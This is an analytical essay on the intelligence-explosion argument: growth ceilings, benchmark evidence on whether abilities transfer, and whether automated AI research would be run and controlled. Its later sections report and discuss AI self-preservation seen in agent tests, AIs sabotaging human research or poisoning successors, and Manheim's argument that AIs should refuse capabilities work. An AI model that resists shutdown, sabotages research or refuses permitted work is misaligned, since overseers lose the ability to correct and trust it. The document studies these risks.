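| Ceiling | Why growth would stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments to learn about the world, and can't predict chaotic systems far ahead |
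| Intelligence per unit of resources | The solar system has one star, and expansion beyond it is slow |
| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows |
| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may be far from the best use of the same compute |
| Training data | Some skills depend on information that nobody has recorded |
| The starting system | Flaws in the first AI may stall the process before it reaches any other ceiling |

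People who discuss superintelligence often assume that an explosion would continue to the first of these ceilings and produce something close to omniscient. Ord warns that it might stop much lower, and that different explosions might stop at different heights. A new type of chip or algorithm would lift the lower ceiling that the old type imposed. In Burtsev's model, such a breakthrough can set off a new burst of self-improvement after an earlier one has died down, so progress might come in several bursts separated by slower periods.

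With a minimum generation time and a ceiling, an explosion would pass through several phases. In Ord's account, growth is exponential at first, at the speed of human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. When rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed, like the fivefold yearly growth above. Finally, capability levels off near the ceiling. Ord considers this sequence plausible but not certain. It depends on each round improving capability by the same percentage. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth at the minimum generation time would be linear.

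### Room above us

None of these limits rules out superintelligence, which requires only that the ceiling on AI ability be far enough above ours. No good reason has emerged for placing that ceiling at human level (see the discussion of machine learning), but nobody knows how much higher it is.

Burtsev's scenarios set a fixed limit for current methods, with broad competence halfway to it and far greater ability four-fifths of the way. Going from the first level to the second takes 72 years without feedback from AI to AI research. With the strongest feedback he considers, it takes less than six months, and growth then slows as the limit approaches. He chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to make a forecast. Still, a process that always stays finite and has a half-year delay in its feedback loop can go from human-level to vastly superior systems in one burst.

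Reaching infinity on a measure of AI ability isn't sufficient for superintelligence either. METR's time horizon, for example, could in principle become infinite, but this would mean only that a system could do tasks of any length with perfect reliability, provided they were the kinds of task in METR's tests. Ord points out that such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn continually from experience.

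Measurements can give some evidence about whether an explosion is under way, but no finite record can settle whether it is singular. For example, the two versions of the speed explosion, with and without the three-month minimum, have identical records for the first 45 months. Three months later, processor speed is infinite in the version without the minimum and 32 times its starting value in the version with it.

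The statistical test mentioned earlier, which checks whether p is greater than 1, has the same weakness. Suppose there are A AI researchers, and the productivity of each is proportional to log A, so it rises slightly as their number grows. Then dA/dt = A log A, which Ord considers a plausible form, and p equals 1 + 1/log A, using the natural logarithm. Since p is 1.14 when A is a thousand and 1.07 when A is a million, anyone applying the test would predict a singularity at every stage, even though A remains finite at every date. The test could also wrongly rule out a singularity, because a process with a p below 1 today could have a much higher one later.

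Ord still counts a p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and a p below 1 as some evidence against. He would also look at whether p is rising, and how quickly and how far generation time can fall. Companies already know how long their training runs take, and he suggests governments might require them to report it.

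## Whether gains in AI research carry over to other abilities

The premises so far concern only AI research. If they all held, AI systems would become far better than people at improving AI, but not necessarily at medicine, diplomacy or war. Yet people who worry about superhuman AI have those other abilities in mind. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the dangers of AI from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects systems that substantially surpass humans "in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". Good included this breadth in his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Without that definition, one needs a reason to think that gains in AI research will carry over to other abilities.

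### An ability that grows and an ability that matters

Chalmers's version of the argument that doesn't rely on general intelligence uses two abilities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Programming might be an example. H is an ability we care about for its own sake, such as doing science, persuading people or planning a war. Most abilities of this kind are not self-amplifying. Being good at diplomacy, for example, doesn't make someone better at creating systems that are good at diplomacy.

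The argument has three premises:

1. G is self-amplifying.
2. People can create systems with more G than they have themselves.
3. Large enough increases in G bring increases in H.

It follows that, if there are no defeaters, G will explode and H with it. The earlier sections covered the first two premises, and this one covers the third.

Chalmers distinguishes two ways in which H can depend on G. G *strictly tracks* H if a system with a higher G than another always has a higher H too, by at least the same ratio. G *loosely tracks* H if every level of H, however high, is guaranteed once G is high enough. The argument needs only loose tracking. That makes it easier to defend, but loose tracking allows enormous delays. Suppose that G rises 10% in each generation and that we are waiting for H to rise a hundredfold:

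| How H depends on G | Rise in G needed | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| H is proportional to G | 100-fold | 49 |
| An example from Chalmers | 1,000-fold | 73 |
| H is the square root of G | 10,000-fold | 97 |
| H is the base-10 logarithm of G, which starts at 10 | 1 followed by 99 zeros | 2,392 |
| H has a ceiling below 100 times its starting level | No rise is enough | Never |

If each generation takes three months, the wait is 12 years in the first row and about 600 years in the fourth. Chalmers's conclusion is true in both rows, because H eventually passes every level, but in the fourth H rises too slowly for anyone to see an explosion in their lifetime.

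G can also affect H indirectly, if systems with more G are better at *building* systems that have H. Chalmers's example is happiness. There is little reason to expect good designers to be happy, but they might be good at designing happy systems, if they chose to. Similarly, an AI researcher with no talent for diplomacy might still build a good diplomat.

Chalmers considers it an open question how closely ability in AI research correlates with other abilities. He suspects that enough of them do correlate with it to make any explosion "an interesting one", but he offers little evidence for this.

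### Why people are a poor guide

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores across a set of tests. This may be why it seems natural that a machine that can outdo every mathematician could also outdo every military general.

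Psychologists disagree about why human abilities correlate. Some think there is one underlying capacity, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain. Others think that each test draws on many small mental processes, and that different tests share some of them. A third theory is that developing one ability helps develop others, as when a child who reads well learns more about other subjects. All three explanations concern human brains, which have much the same design and develop over many years in which people need many different abilities, whereas a developer can train a program on chess alone.

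The correlations could therefore be weaker or stronger in machines than in humans. Chalmers points out that they don't have to hold for every possible machine. H can still explode if they hold for one type of system that people can build, and its designers keep building that type. The relevant evidence is therefore about today's large AI models.

### Unlimited compute and limited ability

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord points out that one measure of AI could go to infinity while a broader measure stayed bounded. Suppose the broader measure is the number of fields, out of ten, in which a system surpasses every human. If only the system's mathematical ability grew, even without limit, the count would rise by one and then stop. In Chalmers's terms, even loose tracking fails in this case.

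Effective compute, which counts better software as if it were more hardware, is a realistic example. Unlimited effective compute would solve many problems. But much recent progress has come from training models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Ord thinks performance may level off on other tasks. If so, a singularity in effective compute could finish without producing a system that is more capable than a human in every area.

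METR's time horizon is another example, since even an infinite horizon would cover only the kinds of task in METR's tests. Ord adds that another system could still be far better at those tasks, by solving much harder problems or using much less compute.

The earlier sections discuss r, the returns to research effort. Because r describes efficiency, even a firm estimate that it was well above 1 would not settle whether the third premise is true.

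### Two ways for gains to spread

One way gains in AI research could carry over to other abilities is through general training, in which a developer trains a single model on many kinds of material. Whatever makes the model better at AI research also makes it better at other tasks, if they require overlapping abilities. A model that learns from programming to divide a problem into parts and check each part could use the same habits to plan a clinical trial. But it wouldn't learn from programming how many patients drop out of trials, or why.

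The other way is for AI researchers to build what a new field needs by collecting data, writing a simulator, setting practice problems and training a model on them. This is Chalmers's indirect route, since the researchers need no talent for the field themselves. Human researchers have often done this. Bensinger and colleagues recall that programs for the board game Go went within a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one. They use such cases to argue that AI will pass quickly through the human level in general. But people built those programs for one game, and they were useless outside it. Their success is good evidence that researchers can build a system for a particular field, but it is no evidence that general training would give AI the same ability.

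However gains spread to a new field, people or machines must eventually be able to tell good answers from bad ones there. General training can do without this ability for a while if habits learned on checkable problems turn out to be useful elsewhere. An automated team building a system for a new field needs it from the start, because otherwise it can't tell which of its attempts to keep.

| Ability | How to find out whether an answer is good | Usual wait |
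|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Run a proof checker | Seconds to hours |
| Programming | Run tests | Seconds to hours |
| Designing a protein that binds to a target | Make the protein and test it | Days to weeks |
| Persuasion | Ask people what they think before and after | Minutes to months |
| National strategy | See how events turn out, once | Years |

When an AI model's work can't be checked quickly, developers can have people or another AI model judge it. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* warns that noise and bias in automated feedback can lead to changes that don't address a system's real weaknesses, and that if the criteria differ from the real goal, each round of improvement takes the system further off course. A model that practises writing strategy papers for an AI judge may learn what the judge scores highly without getting better at strategy. The survey also cites experiments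 in which models that revised their work without outside evidence made it worse.

Feedback can be as easy to get on dangerous abilities as on harmless ones. A company whose chatbot talks to millions of people could easily measure how well it persuades them, even though persuasion seems like an open-ended, human skill. There is no comparable test for wisdom about whether to persuade them.

### What test scores have in common

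Several research groups have looked for a common factor in AI models' benchmark scores, as psychologists do with people's test scores. They measure how much of the variation between models can be explained by a single number for each model. If that number explained 100% of the variation, a model's score on one test would be enough to predict its scores on all the others.

A single general factor usually accounts for a large share of the variance in models' test scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac examined 591 models in 2024 and found a share of 65.6%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models and found 75%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a more varied set of tests and found about half.

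| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | All with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About 50% |

Epoch AI separately compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of them. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on a benchmark from another category almost as well as on one from the same category.

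AI models appear to be at least as general as people, but the samples mix older and newer models. Krakauer's 19 models range from Llama 2, released in July 2023, to the reasoning models of 2024 and later, and the newer models are better at nearly everything. That would produce a strong common factor even if developers had worked on each ability separately. Similarly, in a group of children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet know more words, because both foot size and vocabulary increase with age.

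Krakauer partly corrects for this by comparing models from the same period on four tests. One factor accounted for 92% of the variance in scores from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% in the next half-year, and 64% after that, when developers began to train models specifically to reason. Krakauer takes this decline as a sign that models are specialising. That may be right, but he acknowledges that the four models in the last period are too few to confirm anything. With four models and four tests, one factor would typically account for about 60% of the variance even if the scores were random.

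However, a 2023 study of 29 models found three factors, which its researchers named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* cites the conflict between single-factor and three-factor results as a sign that researchers haven't yet met the conditions for factor analysis, and adds that AI may need different tests from people. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports a single factor but also finds links that it doesn't explain. For example, models that were good at mathematics did better than the factor predicted on a general-knowledge test that includes scientific questions.

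Even if scores on different tasks were perfectly correlated across models, we couldn't tell why from the scores alone. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. An explosion in AI research would also improve other abilities in the deep world, but in the contingent world they would improve only if someone worked on each one.

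Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent world because of what remains in the scores after the general factor is removed. Models score high on the next factor if they are good at acting as agents on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude, so the factor is called "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and its models had become excellent at this without becoming exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI says this is not strong evidence, and the factor is only on the edge of statistical significance. The factor also no longer describes Claude, which had become good at mathematics by 2026, although we can't tell from this change whether the ability came from general training or from work on mathematics.

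Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that developers could not have prepared them for. Outsiders can't see a model's training data, however, so they can't easily tell what is unusual for it. A company could run a cleaner experiment by training a copy of a model further on AI research alone and comparing it with the original on law, biology and negotiation. Any gain in those fields would be transfer, because the extra training didn't cover them.

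### Designing proteins

One AI model used programming, Chalmers's example of G, for a task in biology. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models could design proteins with reasoning and ordinary code, whereas researchers usually use AI models built for biology, such as RFdiffusion. To design a small protein that would attach to the receptor IL-7Rα, GPT-6.2 first proposed ways in which the two proteins might interact. It then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and building blocks that would suit those interactions.

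According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, a protein company called Onava made and tested 322 of the small proteins, and 35 of them (10.9%) attached to their targets, with at least one success for each of the five targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists 18 successes for one target and only one for another. In a different experiment, the models rewrote the parts of small antibodies that attach to a target, and 128 of 182 new versions still attached.

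| Task | GPT-6 models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Making small proteins that attach to a target (laboratory) | 10.9% | 19% (RFdiffusion) |
| Building a protein around a given piece (computer test) | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall shape (computer test) | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fitting a small molecule to a protein (computer test) | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

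The fact that a general-purpose system can compete with specialised ones in a field this technical is good evidence that abilities spread, but several details weaken it. The two laboratory figures come from separate experiments, and the general model did worse. It also relied on specialised models to supply the amino-acid sequences and choose which candidates to test. An unreleased model achieved the 43.7%, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same test. Some of the computer tests may have rewarded memory, and the models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. Attaching to a target is only an early step towards a medicine, which must also be safe and effective.

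The protein results don't show how much of the model's performance came from general training and how much from deliberate work on the new field. They do show that a model can use code to make initial progress in a field where it has no specialised equipment, and an automated AI researcher would be very good at using code this way.

### Where answers are hard to check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They still regard AI as a transformative technology and think the prospect of recursive self-improvement deserves study.

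Much of the evidence in earlier sections fits this description. AI systems settled famous mathematical problems in a year when companies still relied on people to choose research directions. Abilities are uneven even within AI research. OpenAI's agents are far better at monitoring training runs than at writing complex code for inference, so G may be several abilities.

A gap can widen, however, while both abilities improve. Suppose that H is the square root of G, as in the third row of the first table. When G has risen a hundredfold, H has risen tenfold, so the ratio of G to H has also risen tenfold. A widening gap is therefore evidence against strict tracking, but it would count against loose tracking only if open-ended work stopped improving, and Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

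The gap is also hard to measure, because it exists where the quality of work is hard to judge. If nobody can reliably tell a wise plan from one that is only plausible, nobody can say how much better this year's models are at planning than last year's. Models may have made some progress that the tests are too poor to detect, and some of their apparent progress may only be better writing.

Chan and colleagues think the crucial question is how widely training on checkable tasks generalises. They allow that AI could become superhuman in narrow domains such as mathematics and hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. On present evidence, this looks more likely than all abilities improving together. The gap might not last, because a large automated workforce could develop better checks for the fields that lack them. Whether it would succeed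 depends on the field, since research today cannot show how a policy will turn out over thirty years.

### Thinking and getting things done

Even a system that surpassed people at every kind of thinking might not be able to do everything it thought of. Intelligence is usually defined as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which doesn't separate thinking from the ability to act on it. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to the essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Vinding argues that people switch between this broad meaning and a narrower one, cognitive ability, when they give reasons to expect an explosion in cognitive ability and then draw conclusions about an explosion in the ability to achieve goals.

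Vinding argues that if everybody woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would drive no faster and power stations would supply no more energy. People might improve these things more quickly, but most engines and power plants already reach 15–40% of the efficiency that physics allows, so people could double it at most a couple of times. Vinding adds that computing power grew exponentially for decades while economic growth stayed steady or slowed a little.

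The thought experiment shows that the two abilities differ, but it is less convincing about how far apart they would stay. Efficiency is only one limit. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries thousands of times more energy than people use, and a better vaccine needs hardly more energy than a worse one. The record of economic growth comes from decades when computers calculated and people did the research, so it is a poor test of what happens if computers do both. Vinding is more convincing about the pace, because new machines and power plants have to be built with existing ones, and greater intelligence wouldn't eliminate delays such as waiting for concrete to set.

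In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) similarly distinguish intelligence, meaning what a person's own mind can do, from "techne", which also covers the problems a person can solve with tools and machines. Human intelligence has changed little over recorded history, but techne has grown enormously, and it varies more from person to person than intelligence does. They conclude that if machines overtake us in techne, the transition will probably be long and gradual, because machines would pass the worst-equipped people well before the best-equipped.

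AI could still cross a wide range quickly if it improves fast enough. Techne can also increase suddenly in a way that intelligence can't. Someone who gets access to a well-run laboratory can solve new problems the same day. An AI system can get access too, and its developers can pass on what one copy learns about the equipment to all the others.

AI models are already helping with scientific research. OpenAI says that its GPT-6 Astra model can work directly in specialist software to inspect data and help researchers decide what to study next. GPT-6.2 could not physically make proteins, but Onava could. A year earlier, Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had contributed to new laboratory work, and that AI's gains in biology had come more slowly than in mathematics or physics because they depend on real experiments.

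In each of these cases an organisation gave the AI access to its tools for its own reasons. A system that needs tools, experiments or cooperation can usually get them only as fast as people provide them. Kapoor and colleagues therefore expect the speed of AI's effects on society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. They contrast this with "technological determinism", the view that superintelligence would simply overcome such obstacles. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains and regulators need convincing. A system that was very good at persuasion might win over regulators, but persuasion would not make a cell culture grow faster.

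The delay between thinking and acting is shortest when the only tool needed is a computer. Hacking is similar to programming, an attack works or fails within seconds, and the targets are already online. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, up from 78.5% for OpenAI's previous best model. Gains in AI research would probably carry over to hacking almost immediately, years before they carried over to anything that requires a new factory or a vote in parliament.

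## Whether anyone would run the process, and whether humans could control the result

The capacity to build better AI systems leads to an explosion only if somebody uses it. A company could own a model able to design a far better successor but never use it to do so, because a government forbade it, the money ran out or the model refused. Chalmers summarizes his account of an explosion as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation". The earlier sections covered the first two conditions. Manifestation means that the systems, or the people who own them, actually use the capacity. Chalmers is inclined to think that obstacles to manifestation are the most serious.

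### What could stop the process

Chalmers assumes that whoever can do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. He calls whatever might prevent this a defeater, which can be situational or motivational. Situational defeaters include a world war, an accident with a new technology, or a shortage of energy or money. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, though he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of superhuman AI. Motivational defeaters include people deciding not to build such systems, and governments using law, money or force to stop those who try. The systems might also be unwilling to create more intelligent successors, because people designed them that way or because they concluded that such successors were not in their interests.

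A defeater, in Chalmers's argument, prevents AI systems from using a capacity they have. If the proportionality thesis is false and a superhuman AI can't build anything better than itself, the capacity never existed, and one of his premises is wrong. A treaty banning the work would be a defeater, because every premise could be true and there would still be no explosion. Estimating the probability of an explosion from the argument therefore requires estimating how likely defeaters are. Chalmers thinks the most likely ones are motivational, but that it is "far from obvious" there will be any.

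A believer in the explosion might reply that a single superhuman AI with a strong wish to create greater ones would be enough. Chalmers accepts that this may be right if that system comes first, but other superhuman systems might already be able to stop it if it comes later.

### Whether an AI would have reason to improve itself

Designers might not have to give an AI the wish to improve itself. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued in 2012 that an AI with almost any goal has reason to improve itself, because a more capable system is more likely to achieve the goal. An AI that wanted only to cure malaria, for example, would have reason to get better at biology. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that AIs able to improve themselves "probably will".

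The argument assumes that the improved system would still pursue the original goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that an AI would have good reason to doubt this. He starts from the usual case for fearing advanced AI: a highly capable system can have any goal, it will tend to seek resources and protect itself whatever its goal is, and getting an AI to have the goals its makers intended (alignment) is hard. If these claims are true, an AI that builds a more capable successor takes the same risk that people take when they build AI.

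Salib argues that an AI can't reliably solve this problem by training its successor with the same rewards it received itself, because rewards don't reliably determine goals. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world, where each chest needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped it earn more rewards. The researchers then put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, and it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It had apparently learned to value keys, even though it had been rewarded only for opening chests.

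Salib applies this to an imaginary AI whose makers reward it for producing paper clips. It learns to value bending metal, because that is how it earned its rewards. It trains a successor with the same rewards, and the successor discovers that casting paper clips is faster and learns to value casting. This benefits the factory's owner, but the original AI now has a more capable rival that wants the metal for something other than bending. The original can't prevent this by copying its goal into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to interpret.

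According to Salib, whether an AI would refrain from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning an improved version with its own goals.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger to people, before allowing for likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves itself, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
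| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves itself without pausing | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Holds back until it can align a successor | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Holds back until it has all three abilities | Low |
| Align, then the other two in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects AI to gain easier abilities before harder ones, so he considers the third row by far the most likely. Nearly everyone can understand why a powerful AI with the wrong goals would be dangerous, few people can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". The dangerous orders in the table would be likely only if alignment were easy, and then people could probably solve it too.

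That last inference is too quick. An AI with a simple goal might find it easy to pass that goal on, while people still struggled to specify everything they care about. And solving alignment for its own purposes would not make an AI share ours.

Competition could also push AI systems to improve themselves against their own interests, as Salib thinks it may be pushing human developers to improve AI against theirs. But he suggests that AI systems might cooperate better than people do, because they could show one another their code and there would be few of them at first. They might also sabotage human research by corrupting data or planting bugs.

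Some AI systems would have no reason to hold back from building a successor. A reply in the online discussion *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM* describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to increase capability itself. ("Foom" is slang for a very fast intelligence explosion.) Such an AI could welcome a successor with different preferences, as long as the successor didn't destroy the conditions for further growth. Chalmers's believer needs a system of this kind.

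Other systems could improve themselves without changing their goals, for example by running on faster chips. Salib concedes that better hardware is relatively safe for the AI, but says the improvement would be limited and a very large gain in speed might still change the system's goals. He adds that building the hardware might require a chip factory, which people would probably notice. An AI could also decide that the risk was worth taking. Companies usually stop running old models once they have better ones, and Salib sees this as a reason for an AI to obstruct human research. But an AI that expects its owner to replace it anyway has less to lose by building a successor whose goals are at least close to its own.

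Salib's argument is about an AI that decides for itself whether to improve. The best reply is that in today's companies, people make that decision and assign the work to AI systems, so the process doesn't depend on what those systems want. Salib acknowledges that people could push AI to superhuman levels without self-improving AI.

The record since 2024 favours this reply. Salib pointed out that GPT-4 could explain the risk that a more capable AI would pose to a less capable one, though it was not yet very good at AI research. Its successors do a large share of that research, and progress at Anthropic has sped up instead of levelling off. Salib could answer that AI systems don't control whether the research continues, or that they are not yet the goal-directed systems he had in mind. His argument may still be right about goal-directed systems, but it gives little reason to expect a pause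 in the research while people are in charge.

### People who want it to happen

The leading AI companies have said they aim to automate AI research and development, according to Chan and colleagues, who also report that these companies are investing a larger share of the American economy than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program did combined. AI research suits automation because nearly all of it happens on computers and much of it has clear measures of success. The first company to automate it would gain a large advantage over its competitors.

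Fear of the result has not removed developers' motive to run the process. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) describes a blog post in which Anthropic warned that recursive self-improvement, which the company was itself helping to bring about, may come sooner than expected.

Governments may reason the same way. Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the United States might prevent human-level or superhuman AI because of the risk of an explosion. The consensus was that it would not, since prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power built such AI first.

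In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, Manheim argues that humanity could stop this research in the near term but probably won't. He hopes that AI systems, which may be in a different position, will refuse to do it. Widespread refusal would be a motivational defeater of the kind Chalmers described. However, it would have to persist despite companies' efforts to overcome it, since a developer whose model refuses to do research can retrain it or use another one.

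### What prevention would have to achieve

Chan and colleagues propose that governments should be able to slow or limit automated AI research. A government could require companies to show that they monitor their automated research properly before they continue, or it could cap how much capabilities may rise in a given period. Inspectors could watch the data centres where the research runs and could pause particular jobs. Countries could also develop ways to check that others were keeping to an agreement. They warn that governments could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one.

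A measure counts as a defeater only if it stops people and AI systems from using their capacity, and a delay may not be enough. Suppose a rule limited AI to doubling its intelligence each year, on some agreed scale. The rule would prevent an explosion that took months, but AI could still go from human level to a hundred times that in about seven years. The rule would therefore defeat the claim that the rise will be fast, but not Chalmers's argument for superintelligence, because he allows decades for each step.

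Prevention also has to cover everyone who could run the process. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a ban covered only the leading companies, others might catch up within months. They would still need large numbers of chips, which is why many proposals focus on data centres.

Even a delay could be valuable. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that the amount of time available for alignment research matters even if AI systems do most of the work. Genewein and colleagues include the practical design of a deliberate slowdown in their list of open research questions.

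### From superhuman to uncontrolled

No definition of superhuman AI implies that it would escape control. The physicists of the Manhattan Project understood the bomb far better than the generals and politicians who decided what to do with it. AI that surpasses every mathematician has so far proved what people asked it to prove. Chalmers also describes a system that answers questions or carries out tasks but has no goals of its own. He thinks it would probably pose fewer risks in responsible hands, though he doubts that people would build only that kind of AI.

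To conclude that superhuman AI would lead to catastrophe, one needs at least three further premises:

1. The system has goals that conflict with ours.
2. It has the means to act on those goals, even if people resist.
3. People fail to notice the danger, or fail to correct it in time.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) separates two claims that often underlie the first and third premises: that artificial agents tend by default to have desires we don't want them to have, and that developers would find it hard to make sure they had removed all such tendencies before releasing a system. Someone could accept the first claim and still think that careful testing would catch these tendencies.

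The best-known of these tendencies is self-preservation, since avoiding being switched off helps with almost any goal. People could also deliberately give an AI this goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that some people might do so because they would be happy for AI to replace humanity, and others because they want a more human-like companion.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research separately put existing AI agents in difficult situations and saw behaviour that resembled these predictions. The paper adds that this behaviour doesn't show that the systems want to survive. An agent that resists interruption because training rewarded it for finishing tasks could still be dangerous, but its developers might be able to fix the problem by changing the rewards.

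The second premise requires more than intelligence. A system with internet access and great hacking skill would have considerable means to act, far more than one that could only print proofs.

### Whether control has to be perfect

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people can't fully control advanced AI at all. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, complains that researchers work on the control problem without any proof that it has a solution. He illustrates the difficulty with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

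- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it thinks the passenger needs exercise.

Each step down the list makes the car less likely to follow a foolish order and gives the passenger less control. People who keep control can give harmful orders, and letting the AI take over means giving up control. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement provides both control and safety.

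This trade-off is real, but it falls well short of showing that catastrophe is likely. By the same standard, nobody has safe control of an ordinary car, since drivers make mistakes. People accept partial safety almost everywhere. Yampolskiy answers that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when humanity's existence is at stake. A 1% chance of extinction would be terrible, but methods that reduced the risk from 50% to 1% would still be well worth having.

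He also quotes a short "proof" that the control problem has no global solution. In it, someone takes an AI that has been proved safe, strips out its safeguards and distributes the altered version so widely that nobody can recall it. This shows that safe AI doesn't prevent other people from making unsafe AI, but not that the original was uncontrollable or that nobody could stop the altered version.

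Yampolskiy is on firmer ground when he considers repeated self-improvement, which he treats as the worst case. He quotes Yudkowsky's view that the thing to prove impossible would be a low *cumulative* chance of failure over many rounds of self-modification. Suppose that the first new generation of AI has a 1% chance of escaping control. What happens after that depends on whether control gets better or worse:

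| Chance of losing control in each generation | Total chance after 7 generations | After 49 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 7% | 39% |
| 1%, then half as much each time | 2% | 2% |
| 1%, then twice as much each time | 82% | 100% |

The risks are invented, but a hundredfold rise does take 7 generations at a gain of 100% each and 49 at a gain of 10%. A small risk can add up to a large one if people take it often enough, but the total can stay small, however many generations there are, if each is safer than the last by a wide enough margin.

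Some researchers hope to achieve this with AI's help. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, part of a series of essays on solving the alignment problem, aims for enough control over AI systems' motivations and options to put them to work on safety, above all on making the next generation safe. On this view, people can start with a method that works for current systems, even if it wouldn't work for superintelligence, because those systems can help with the next.

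There is some evidence that AI can do this kind of work. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety research. But if the current generation already has the wrong goals, its help with the next one may do more harm than good, and people would have to detect this without relying on that generation's own reports.

Published estimates of success are weak evidence because, as Yampolskiy points out, they are mostly personal opinion. He quotes the researcher Tobias Baumann, who put the chance of aligning advanced AI with its operators' goals at about 90%, or 80% after allowing for the views of others. But Yampolskiy also says that people who think control is impossible have offered no rigorous proof either. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher he quotes, says that failing to solve a problem early on is little evidence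 that it can't be solved.

### Overseeing automated research

Chan and colleagues think that automating AI research would make control harder. Researchers who build a model by hand have many chances to notice that something is wrong. As AI takes over the work, they lose those chances, and they may eventually lose the expertise to recognise or repair a fault. Companies can have AI systems watch one another, but nobody yet knows how to make this reliable, and recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee. If the AI doing the research had the wrong goals, it could also "poison" the development of its successors, so that they inherited the fault.

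Outsiders would be even less likely to notice. Companies use their newest systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research before anyone else knew. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments require standard reports on automated research, and perhaps place independent auditors inside some companies. Auditors would help only if they could keep up with the pace of development. An auditor who needs a month to examine each model could keep up with two new models a year, but not with one every week.

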